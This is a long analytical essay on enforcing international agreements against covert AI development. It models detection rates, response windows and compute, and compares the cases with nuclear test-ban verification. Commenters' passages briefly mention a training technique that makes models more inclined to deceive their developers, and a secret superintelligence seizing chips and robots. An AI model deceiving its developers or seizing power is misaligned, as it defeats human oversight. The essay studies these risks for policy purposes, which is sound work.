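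Critics doubt that the threat has a clear trigger. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable event, a missile launch, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also calls the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. A commenter who writes as one of the proposal's authors replied under Wildeford and Delaney's article that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be a clear line. The commenter thinks this would take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. Governments could refine the line in talks.

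A treaty would partly answer this objection. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is a violation whatever it is used for. But the parties would still have to decide which violations justify an attack. Hardly any government would bomb a warehouse over 100 chips, and a careful cheater could add chips a few hundred at a time.

Detecting the project is harder still. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might hide their work underground or spread it over many sites. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Another commenter, defending the proposal, answered that states can already watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of chips, and that they could agree to keep their compute concentrated so that this stays true.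 Barnett and Scher agree that visibility is probably high today, but they think the arrangement is stable only while visibility stays high. Security at AI projects would have to keep out terrorists while remaining weak enough for rival governments to get in.

Sabotage is a poor substitute for detecting hidden clusters because it requires better intelligence than milder penalties do. A government can impose sanctions once it is confident that a rival has a secret cluster somewhere, but to sabotage the cluster, it has to know where it is or at least have a way into its network.

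Wildeford and Delaney also think the threat of retaliation could deter the saboteur. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable, and that this would have to change before a threat of such strikes was believable.

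AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a published defence of the proposal, responds that a state with sole access to superintelligence could completely dominate its rivals, so other powers would treat such a project as an imminent threat to their existence, even if they were promised it was for peaceful use. If so, they would accept a high risk of war to stop it. Which side is right depends on what a government would believe when it found the cluster. Its evidence might be a building full of chips and a few intercepted messages, and superintelligence would still be a forecast. A treaty could help because the government could then point to a broken promise as well as a forecast.

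Even a successful attack may achieve little. Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner can rebuild a data center or move the work elsewhere, and MIRI doubts that sabotage could reliably deny a rival progress. MIRI's staff distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden act fail, from deterrence by punishment, which penalizes it. Sabotage is mainly denial. It is meant to stop a discovered project, and a discovery counts toward the effective detection probability only if the project stops. But if the attackers only destroy the cluster, the violator loses only its chips and buildings. If that loss is 5 and the possible gain is 100, the effective detection probability must be about 95% to deter the violation. To make up for weak detection, the attackers would have to threaten something well beyond the cluster.

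*Against racing to AGI* warns that milder forms of sabotage may stop working if AI improves surveillance and cyber defence enough for projects to resist covert attack. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher compare four futures and rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage and low under a negotiated halt, which they favour. However, their institute's draft treaty also allows for disrupting a violator's AI development, so the difference in risk may be smaller than their ratings suggest. The treaty would still let governments try inspections and diplomacy before using force.

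### When the penalty comes too late

All these threats work only if the other parties can still punish the violator, which they cannot do once it has won a decisive advantage. Suppose they would eventually discover 60% of hidden clusters, but half of those discoveries would come after the project had succeeded. The effective detection probability is then 30%. Doubling the penalty would deter more governments, but it would not raise that probability. If every discovery came too late, the effective probability would be zero and no penalty would deter anyone.

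The penalty may also shrink well before that point, as the covert project gives its owner better cyber defences or new weapons. Suppose a government would gain 150 from a cluster that stayed hidden, and faces a 20% chance of discovery, spread evenly over the life of the project. If it would lose 900 whenever discovery came, it would expect to lose 60 by building the cluster, so it would comply. If it would lose 900 for discovery in the first half of the project but only 100 in the second, it would expect to gain 20, so it would cheat. Planners who assumed the full penalty throughout would have thought a 20% chance of discovery comfortably above the 14% needed to deter it.

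Wildeford and Delaney do not expect the penalty to vanish. They think a rival could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to keep the ability to strike back, even against a country with superintelligence, and that it might also steal the model and close the gap. The leader would then stay open to punishment for longer and gain less. The proposal's defenders reply that the gap in capabilities is what matters, and that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap.

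Extreme penalties could push a violator to build more chips and finish sooner. A government that would face the same ruinous penalty for 100 secret chips as for 100,000 has no reason to stop at 100. If its rivals discover the project halfway through, its safest course may be to finish as fast as it can, because only a decisive advantage would then protect it from the penalty. Under a graduated scale, such as the one in the MIRI draft, a violator that continues faces a heavier penalty, which gives it a reason to stop.

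### Certainty and severity

Becker's cheapest policy depends on offenders giving equal weight to the chance of punishment and its severity. People with experience of the courts have long doubted that they do. Becker quotes a British lord who said in 1965 that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment". He also cites two early statistical studies, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, that compared American states using the FBI's figures for seven serious crimes. Both found less crime in states where conviction was more likely and in states where punishment was harsher, and the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect.

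*Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a later survey in an encyclopedia of law and economics, covers regression studies of states, police regions, university campuses and individuals. Most of these studies also find that the probability of punishment deters crime and that severity has a smaller deterrent effect. These correlations could mislead. For example, high crime may overstretch a state's courts so that they convict a smaller share of offenders, which would make conviction look like a stronger deterrent than it is.

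Becker explains this pattern by assuming that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments that courts use. Someone who likes risk gives little weight to a small chance of a very bad outcome, so making the outcome worse changes little. Governments might behave similarly for another reason. A leader who would fall from power after a loss of 900 has no personal reason to fear a loss of 9,900 more than a loss of 900, so the heavier penalties in the lower rows of the table at the start would not deter that leader any further.

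It is unclear how far the evidence on crime applies to states. The studies cover many thousands of offences and penalties of a few months or years in prison, whereas an AI agreement might see one serious violation in a decade and a penalty that includes war. Burglars may act on impulse, while a government that builds a hidden cluster must plan it for months and can ask its analysts to estimate the risk, so it might respond more to severity. But a convicted burglar can be fairly sure of going to prison, while a government caught cheating has Iklé's reasons to hope that nothing will happen. Certainty of punishment is therefore rarer between states and probably more valuable.

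States may not announce the violations they find. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (*International Organization*, 2018) argues that under some conditions exposing violations puts more strain on an agreement, and that governments that know this withhold their intelligence. A government that found a rival's hidden cluster might keep quiet for fear that other countries would conclude that everyone was cheating and start clusters of their own. That silence would make punishment less certain, however good the satellites were.

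Becker's own analysis gives little support to an agreement that combines harsh threats with weak monitoring. He finds that as an offence becomes more harmful, both the chance of conviction and the punishment should rise. He uses this to explain why states pursue murder more thoroughly than petty theft and also punish it more. If a hidden cluster could do as much harm as supporters of these agreements fear, then by the same reasoning governments should spend more on finding it, even after they have agreed on the heaviest penalty they are prepared to carry out.

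## How the speed of covert research changes the calculation

The parties to an agreement have to find a hidden cluster in time to respond, and their chance of doing so depends on how hard the cluster is to find and how long the covert project takes. An informant or a suspicious electricity company may expose a ten-year project, but a six-month project could finish before anyone has looked.

### From a monthly rate to a probability

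Let m be the detection rate, the chance per month that the other parties find a violation that is still under way. Let w be the response window in months, which runs from the start of the violation to the moment when a response would come too late. If m is 5%, a hidden cluster has a 95% chance of surviving one month and, if the months are independent, a 54% chance of surviving twelve. Dividing the months into ever shorter steps turns this product into e^(−mw), which here is 55%. The chance of a timely finding is therefore:

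1 − e^(−mw)

At a rate of 5% a month, that is 45% for a 12-month window, 26% for six months and 14% for three. Setting it equal to the deterrence threshold G / (G + L) and solving for m gives the lowest detection rate that deters a cheater:

m ≥ ln(1 + G/L) / w

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses the invented gains and losses from before.

| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Response window | Detection rate needed | Average wait for a finding |
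|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 24 months | 0.0044 a month | 19 years |
| 100 | 900 | 6 months | 0.018 a month | 57 months |
| 10,000 | 900 | 24 months | 0.10 a month | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 900 | 6 months | 0.42 a month | 2.4 months |

Faster covert research moves a government down this table in two ways. The project reaches its goal sooner, which shortens the window. The gain also rises, because rivals who discover the project late have less time to catch up, and a short project is more likely to finish before chips fail, staff defect or a new leader cancels it. The two effects multiply. In the example, the shorter window alone raises the required rate fourfold and the larger gain alone raises it about 24-fold, so together they raise it about 95-fold.

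Confirming a detection and responding to it also take time, which leaves less time to find the project. If a project needs six months and the other parties need three to agree on a response, they have only three months to find it, so the required detection rate doubles. If they need six months to agree, no detection rate is high enough.

The formula assumes a constant detection rate, but a covert project may be easiest to spot while it is gathering chips. Suppose monitors have a 20% chance of detecting the project at that stage and detect it at a rate of 3% a month afterwards. Cutting the research time from 12 months to six then lowers the chance of detecting the project in time from 44% to 33%. Without the early chance, it would fall from 30% to 16%. Faster research therefore weakens monitoring less when that monitoring concentrates on the chip supply.

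### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan, includes the response window in a model of an entire agreement. A leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research. Either country can secretly resume the paused research. The model covers one review period at a time, and a country that secretly resumes cannot reverse that decision before the period ends.

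Each country values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at a further 4. If both develop AI, each expects half of that 4. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
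| Both pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the model and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The first result depends only on the order of the numbers. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 from a mutual pause.

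Monitoring can change this. The two countries agree on a detection rate and pay for it in advance. If one cheats and the other finds out in time, the second can restart its own research. Both are then back in the race, with a payoff of 1.0 each. In Iklé's terms this is a restorative measure, because the cheater loses only what the agreement was worth to it.

The threat works only if the injured country would carry it out, so the strategic control it regains by restarting must be worth more than the extra development costs and danger. In the example, restarting wins back half of the control. That half is worth 2, and the country has a 60% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 points, a loss of 0.2 of the value of survival. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the country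 restarts. But if the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race were above about 53% instead of 40%, the country would keep waiting, and a rival that knew this could cheat without fearing a restart.

Given a credible restart, a cheater gains 0.7 over complying if it escapes and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. The threshold formula gives a required detection probability of 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%. For the follower's window of 12 months, the required detection rate is ln(2.2/1.5) / 12, or 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding would be about 31 months. An attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, and governments might refuse to run that risk even if they expected nobody to try.

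The countries will also spend only a limited amount on monitoring. In the example, a monthly detection rate of m costs each country 27 × m. A rate of 0.0319 costs 0.86, which leaves each country with 1.64 from cooperating. Since racing yields 1.0, neither country would spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, so the rate cannexceed 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 a month. At that maximum rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring that would deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Even if the window is long enough, the two countries may still race, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

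### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In the model, both countries keep building data centers during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. The model assumes square-root returns, meaning that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A country that breaks out after two years starts with the same AI models it had when the pause began, but with 16 times the compute and four times the research capacity. It therefore needs less time than it would have needed at the start to pass the leader's frontier, which the pause has frozen.

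| Months into the pause | Follower's response window | Detection rate needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 a month | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 a month | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 a month | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 a month | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 a month | 0.70 |

The chance of detection needed for deterrence stays at 32% throughout, but monitors have less and less time to achieve it. After 24 months, the two countries would be better off racing than paying for enough monitoring. The agreement can hold until month 18.9 at the latest, although the follower is still as far behind in capability as it was at the start.

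A fixed standard for detection would fail for the same reason. Suppose negotiators require monitors to find any violation within a year, which is fast enough for a breakout in the first month of the pause. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and monitors find it ten months later, the monitors have met the standard, but the follower had already passed the leader 8.61 months after breaking out.

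The final date is sensitive to the inputs. It falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its research, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. It also falls to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. Gan also finds that the two countries could extend the agreement to month 25.5 by verifiably doing the same amount of safety research, since this would make cooperation safer and so more valuable to both. Plan A's final pause would last about five years, which is beyond all of these dates.

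In the model, the follower secretly resumes its whole national research program and benefits from all the compute its country has added. A hidden cluster might not grow like that. If the other parties tracked every new chip, the cluster would have to rely on the chips it had at the start, and its window would shrink more slowly. Negotiators therefore have a reason to control new chips even if they no longer expect to find all the old ones.

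### Rivals of similar strength

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower is six months behind but has a 12-month window, because 81% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader. As it catches up with a leader that has stopped, it has less left to learn, so it slows down. A follower that relied on its own research would not slow down.

If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, or 0.087 findings a month. That is above the 0.0556 that either country would pay for, so the agreement can't start unless monitoring becomes much cheaper. At half the cost, the required window falls to 3.45 months and an agreement becomes possible. At the original cost, an agreement would require the leader to be at least 11.6 months ahead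 of a rival with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half its compute, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter.

If two countries have equal capability, a breakout puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the window is zero and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is enough, an agreement is never possible at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months of progress, an agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. For the United States and China, the result depends as much on how much a lead of a few months would matter as on how well they could monitor each other.

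Unequal prospects also bring the last date forward. If the leader expects to win 55% of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from both a race and cooperation, because it gets the same smaller share in each. This makes breaking out more tempting, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader's share is 60%, it falls to month 2.9.

### How much weight the model can bear

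The dates follow from one set of assumptions and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the costs and the chances of catastrophe. The follower's research path is also fixed in advance, so the follower does not respond to the treaty by investing more or less. The leader's window is set at 12 months. If that window shrank as compute grew, and a leader's breakout became decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the last date would move up to month 12.4.

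The paper assumes that every finding is true and public, and that a timely restart restores the race to what it would have been. It leaves out false alarms, private intelligence, renegotiation and the risk that inspections expose military secrets. Some of these omissions probably make agreement look too easy, but others may make it look too hard, because countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it.

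A higher risk of catastrophe also has opposing effects on the agreement. When Gan replaces the chosen figures with those from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause about 2%. Cooperation is far more valuable, but a race is so dangerous that the leader would do better to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so the follower can ignore any threat of a restart. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, and at the baseline cost the agreement is possible from then until month 10.4. With a much lower risk, 28% for a race, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The fear that leads governments to sign such a treaty can therefore weaken the simplest way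 of enforcing it, the threat of a restart. Plan A's supporters share that fear, so they would need some other penalty.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that passing the leader's frozen frontier is valuable to the follower even if the lead is temporary. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader has far more research capacity when it restarts and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. If only that final milestone is decisive, the follower gains little by cheating, and the windows in the table matter much less. A 12-month window is right only if the follower could use a temporary lead at once, for example in cyberattacks.

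### Plan A's case that covert research is too slow

Plan A measures how long a covert project would need to gain a decisive advantage, which is much longer than it would need to catch up with a frozen rival. Its scenario assumes that the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research, so the covert project has about 0.5% as much compute as open research. In their summary of a podcast episode about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report the claim that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones.

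A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post about further research quotes the plan's supplement on covert projects as estimating that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% confidence interval corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 200 million. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million, and another commenter notes that this is before any later detection.

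Chip smuggling gives some idea of whether such numbers are realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these chips. The estimate suggests that a government could collect half a million chips without American officials knowing where each one was. It does not show that anyone could run a hidden cluster of that size, because the buyers did not necessarily hide the chips from their own government or bring them together in one place.

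The next table combines Plan A's estimates with the square-root returns from Gan's model. Neither source makes this calculation, and it is only an illustration. It assumes that the covert project uses all its chips for research, keeps the same share of the world's research compute and gets no outside help.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Compared with open research compute | Pace compared with open research | Time to do one year of open research |
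|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 22 years |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 7% | 14 years |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 12% | 8 years |
| 2.8 million | 2.8% | 17% | 6 years |

Plan A's own estimates suggest that assuming square-root returns overstates a cheater's research speed. The AI Futures Project guesses that a developer with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Square-root returns imply a slowdown of 3.2 times, just below that interval. If the project's central guess held across a 200-fold difference in compute, which is a long extrapolation, 500,000 chips would support research about 60 times slower than the open effort.

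The comparison treats all open research as a single project. If one legal developer had 20 million of the 100 million research chips, the covert project would have 2.5% of that developer's compute and, with square-root returns, would progress at 16% of its pace. Under Plan A, developers would publish their methods, which would make them work more like one project but would also let the covert project see those methods.

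Scott Alexander, who summarises the supplement at Astral Codex Ten, reports that a hidden 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. With a ten-year window and the gains and losses in Gan's example, the required detection rate falls from 0.0319 to 0.0032 findings a month, or one every 26 years on average. Even with a prize of 10,000 against a loss of 900, a rate of about 0.02 a month would be enough to deter.

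Ten years leaves little margin, however, because Plan A's agreement starts in 2029 and holds back superintelligence until 2040, which would give a covert project about 11 years. Alexander therefore treats the hidden chips as a reason not to make the slowdown too long. If the covert project took half as long as estimated, it could finish while the agreement was still in force.

### Leaked algorithms and stolen models

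Chips are hard to smuggle in large numbers, but ideas can reach a covert project through published papers, spies or a researcher who changes sides. The follower in Gan's model does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, which is within the range of the hidden clusters in the table. It still makes up a six-month lag in 12 months because it closes about a tenth of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Halving that learning would extend the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

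A covert project can learn from a rival only until it reaches the frontier. Beyond that point, the follower in Gan's model progresses at about 13% of the pace the leader would reach at the same capability and date. Under Plan A, however, legal research keeps advancing the frontier, so a covert project can keep learning from it. Because a covert project can copy better algorithms but not more compute, the plan has regulators hold back better algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through more compute.

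Commenters on the AI Futures Project announcement question whether regulators could do this. One imagines a company publishing a vague paper about a new training technique. Academics warn an overstretched safety agency that the company's model seems smarter, but rivals have probably copied the technique before the agency makes any progress with the company's regulator. A month later, a report suggests that the technique may be making models more inclined to deceive their developers, and the agency takes another month to raise this with the President. The commenter doubts that such rules could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and would rather limit chips, which governments can count. Another worries that published techniques could make models that anyone can already download dangerously capable. A third says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, conceded on a podcast that it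 would rely heavily on regulation, because companies might keep making discoveries even if they had to publish them.

Stealing a finished model would save a covert project even more time. Whoever copies a model's weights, the numbers set in training, gets the result of the training run without needing the chips. In Gan's terms, the thief's catch-up time would drop to zero, leaving only the slow research beyond the frontier. Plan A's governments resume scaling up AI in January 2030, once they trust their protection against theft. The AI Futures Project writes that this date could be delayed without harm, but that the plan depends to some extent on the governments eventually agreeing whether theft is possible. It also wants better limits on what a project could gain by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation needs only access to a model that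 customers may legally use.

### AI systems that do the research

The calculations so far assume that the covert project always falls behind by the same factor. AI that improves AI research could change this. In Gan's model, a given amount of compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the intelligence explosion as at the start, so a covert project with 7% of the normal pace would end the process at about 71% of a full-size program's starting speed. At full speed, the whole process takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress takes only the last three. If the other parties had stopped at a shared ceiling, the covert project could gain on them during this acceleration.

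Late discovery is more dangerous for the same reason. A full-speed project found halfway to its goal would have a sixth of its time left, or three months, though monitors may assume that half remains. At 7% of that speed, the remaining work would take about three and a half years, which still leaves time to respond.

It is uncertain how strong the feedback will be. Gan cites forecasts that the AI Futures Project had published by October 2026 for the time between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field. The medians range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, which leaves a real chance of slow progress. Doubling the length of the intelligence explosion to 36 months delays the end of Gan's agreement only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, partly because Gan keeps the follower's catch-up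 time at the start of the pause fixed at 12 months.

For Plan A the more important question is how far clever AI researchers could make up for missing chips. The AI Futures Project says most of the uncertainty in its sixfold estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is currently improving. It also says that how much a ban on large experiments would slow that improvement is an open problem. One commenter on the plan's announcement claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gives no source. The early study that MIRI's staff cite is evidence against that claim, because most of the advances it examined needed few chips, though it did not cover later tests at scale.

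A covert project would progress much faster if research depended less on compute. Under square-root returns, a project with a sixteenth of the compute works at a quarter of the pace. If it worked at half the pace instead, a project with 0.5% of open research compute would keep 27% of the open pace, and could do a year's worth of open research in less than four years. Plan A's decade-long margin might then disappear, even if the project had stolen nothing.

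A more radical objection comes from a commenter on the project's post about further research, who fears that a covert project could train artificial brains much faster than humans learn. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, as the commenter assumes, 1.5 million hidden chips could run more than a million such brains. Nobody knows how to build them, and a defender of the plan replies that open projects would have much more compute to use any algorithm that leaked. That reply is weaker if the covert project discovers the algorithm itself and keeps it secret.

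The danger also depends on when the agreement starts. Plan A begins about a year before AI can automate coding, and its supporters expect covert projects to be much more worrying if governments wait until after that point. A government could then hide chips together with models that already do much of the research.

### When open research stops

A covert project has an easier task if the agreement halts open research, as the MIRI draft nearly does. In the discussion of Plan A's announcement, a member of the AI Futures Project argues that 100,000 hidden chips would help a covert project little under the plan but might help it more under a long halt. In the member's example, governments dismantle the chip industry and negotiations over restarting AI last until 2040. By then, a covert project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient, and is a few years from automating AI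 research and perhaps a few more from superintelligence. The member does not think the outcome is obvious, and it is not clear from the team's own models either.

The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry argues that the window would still be long, for two reasons. Most AI chips may fail after about five years of use, and a covert project could not replace them if nobody was making any. A secret superintelligence would also need large data centers and robot factories to turn its abilities into power, and if none existed, it would have to build them visibly. Under Plan A, by contrast, a covert project could try to seize the enormous legal stock of chips and robots. Its research would take longer, but the other parties might have only days to respond after it succeeded.

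## What weapons treaties required of detection, and what was found

Nobody has yet enforced an agreement against hidden AI clusters, so the evidence on how quickly monitors find secret work comes from weapons treaties. Governments have argued since the 1950s about how much detection these treaties need, and some governments have secretly violated them for years.

### How many inspections a test ban needed

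In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear weapons tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. They asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

The two sides had started further apart. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans suggested 20 visits in 1960 and the Soviets proposed three. Better seismology explains part of the American retreat. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US arms control agency, described it at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in March 1963, published as *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*. Scientists had cut their estimate of relevant tremors in the Soviet Union by a factor of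 two and a half, to about 170 a year. Fisher's staff then excluded events in an average year that could hardly be tests, such as tremors far out at sea or too deep for an explosion, which left between 30 and 40 suspicious tremors.

Senator Hubert Humphrey suggested that the cut from 20 visits to seven matched the fall in the estimate. Fisher thought this too simple, because the two plans covered different tremors. The earlier plan had allowed visits only to tremors above magnitude 4.75, of which the old estimate gave 70 or 80 a year, so inspectors could have visited about one in four. Under the new plan they could visit only about one in 24, but they could choose any of the 170, including the small tremors among which a cheater would most likely hide a test.

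Fisher's figures allow a rough estimate of the chance that inspectors' visits would catch at least one secret test. The estimates in the table are for a year with 35 suspicious natural tremors, assuming that inspectors choose at random among the suspicious events and always recognise the site of a test.

| Secret tests in the year | With three visits | With seven visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 19% |
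| 5 | 34% | 64% |
| 10 | 54% | 85% |

Seven visits are clearly better than three, but the table alone can't show how many are enough, because that depends on what Moscow would gain from a test and lose if it were discovered. If Moscow would gain 100 from a single test and lose 900 if discovered, the deterrence threshold is a 10% chance of detection, so seven visits deter the test and three do not. If it would lose 2,000, the threshold is about 5% and three visits are enough. If it would lose only 50, the threshold is about 67%, and even seven visits fall far short.

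The Soviets also had less to gain from inspections than the United States did. Rusk told the senators that the Soviets could follow events in an open society like the United States fairly easily, through public information and some espionage. They had little need for inspectors there, so admitting inspectors at home looked to them like a one-sided concession. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev often said that more than three visits would amount to spying. In Washington, the committee's chairman, J. William Fulbright, complained that people who wanted more than a certain number of visits were considered patriots, while those who wanted fewer were considered soft on communism.

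In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed a way around the impasse. He noted that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote Pacific regions with few military secrets. He suggested accepting Khrushchev's three visits for the whole country and adding two for the Kurils alone, or three for the Kurils and southern Kamchatka. He thought this would deter secret tests essentially as well as five or six visits anywhere in the country.

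This works because a cheater outside the two earthquake zones has few natural tremors to hide among. If 35 suspicious tremors occurred in a year, only about nine would fall outside the zones, and three visits could check a third of those. An AI agreement could limit visits near military bases in the same way, if few buildings there look like data centers.

By then each side also doubted the other's account of the talks. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken informally, without an interpreter, with a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets came away believing Washington would accept two to four visits, while Dean insisted he had mentioned eight to ten. A Soviet contact named Zhukov later claimed Wiesner, too, had said two or three would be enough. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Zhukov said Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy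 rejected their offer.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks records that Khrushchev withdrew the offer on 15 July 1963. Three weeks later the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, the only kind for which the Americans had needed inspectors.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which draws lessons from the episode for AI agreements, calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. Scientific evidence helped bring the American figure down from 20, but seismologists could not calculate what a secret test was worth to Moscow. Rusk said that even a hundred visits would give no assurance unless the two sides also agreed on matters such as how to select the sites, who would serve on the teams and how large an area they could search.

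### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Rusk named three requirements for an effective test ban. Monitoring had to deter violations, although no system could be foolproof. Any undetected violation had to be too small to affect the military balance substantially. The United States also had to stay ready to resume testing in case the Soviets abandoned the treaty. Much of this approach works by keeping the gain from cheating low, so that a modest chance of detection is enough to deter it.

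Officials disagreed about how much the Soviets could gain from secret tests. In his *Office Diary*, Glenn Seaborg (1963), who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, described a White House meeting that June at which Kennedy asked what the Soviets could achieve in five to seven years of secret underground testing. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, cited a British paper that concluded they could not change the strategic balance. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, said the importance of secret tests depended on what one meant by "strategic balance".

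In the 1970s, the Nixon administration called verification "adequate" if the United States could identify, in time to respond, cheating large enough to pose a significant risk. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective". Nitze, who was advising Reagan on arms control, gave the best-known definition in 1988. He told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Fetter (1998) applies the same test to an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons.

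The two definitions differ little on paper, but the Reagan administration applied its own more strictly and insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The administration's supporters thought the older standard had excused too much. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a 1987 paper from a conservative think tank, criticises the assumption that small violations don't matter and argues that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant. Its main example is a new Soviet intercontinental missile, the SS-25. The paper is advocacy, but it identifies a weakness. A government that allows itself to ignore small violations has to decide which ones are small, and may do so after it has found them.

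Nitze's test is close to effective detection probability, since a violation that monitors notice too late to answer does not count as detected, but it doesn't specify how likely detection has to be. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) writes that monitoring usually means gathering information, while verification means a political judgment about whether a party is complying. He thinks nobody can decide in the abstract how good is "good enough". The Stimson Center (1997), a Washington research institute, likewise expected that no system could confirm that every state had given up every nuclear weapon, and that governments would have to judge whether they could accept the remaining risk.

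Governments can also hide other motives behind that judgment. The preface to *Verification*, Allan Krass's 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all. Daley gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a cheater muffles an underground test by setting it off inside a large cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easy, and supporters stressed how hard it would be in practice.

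He expects the same fight over AI, where negotiators would have to decide how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Those requirements would also depend on the agreement, since 10,000 hidden chips would matter far more under the MIRI draft's near-total halt than under Plan A.

### The numerical goals of nuclear inspectors

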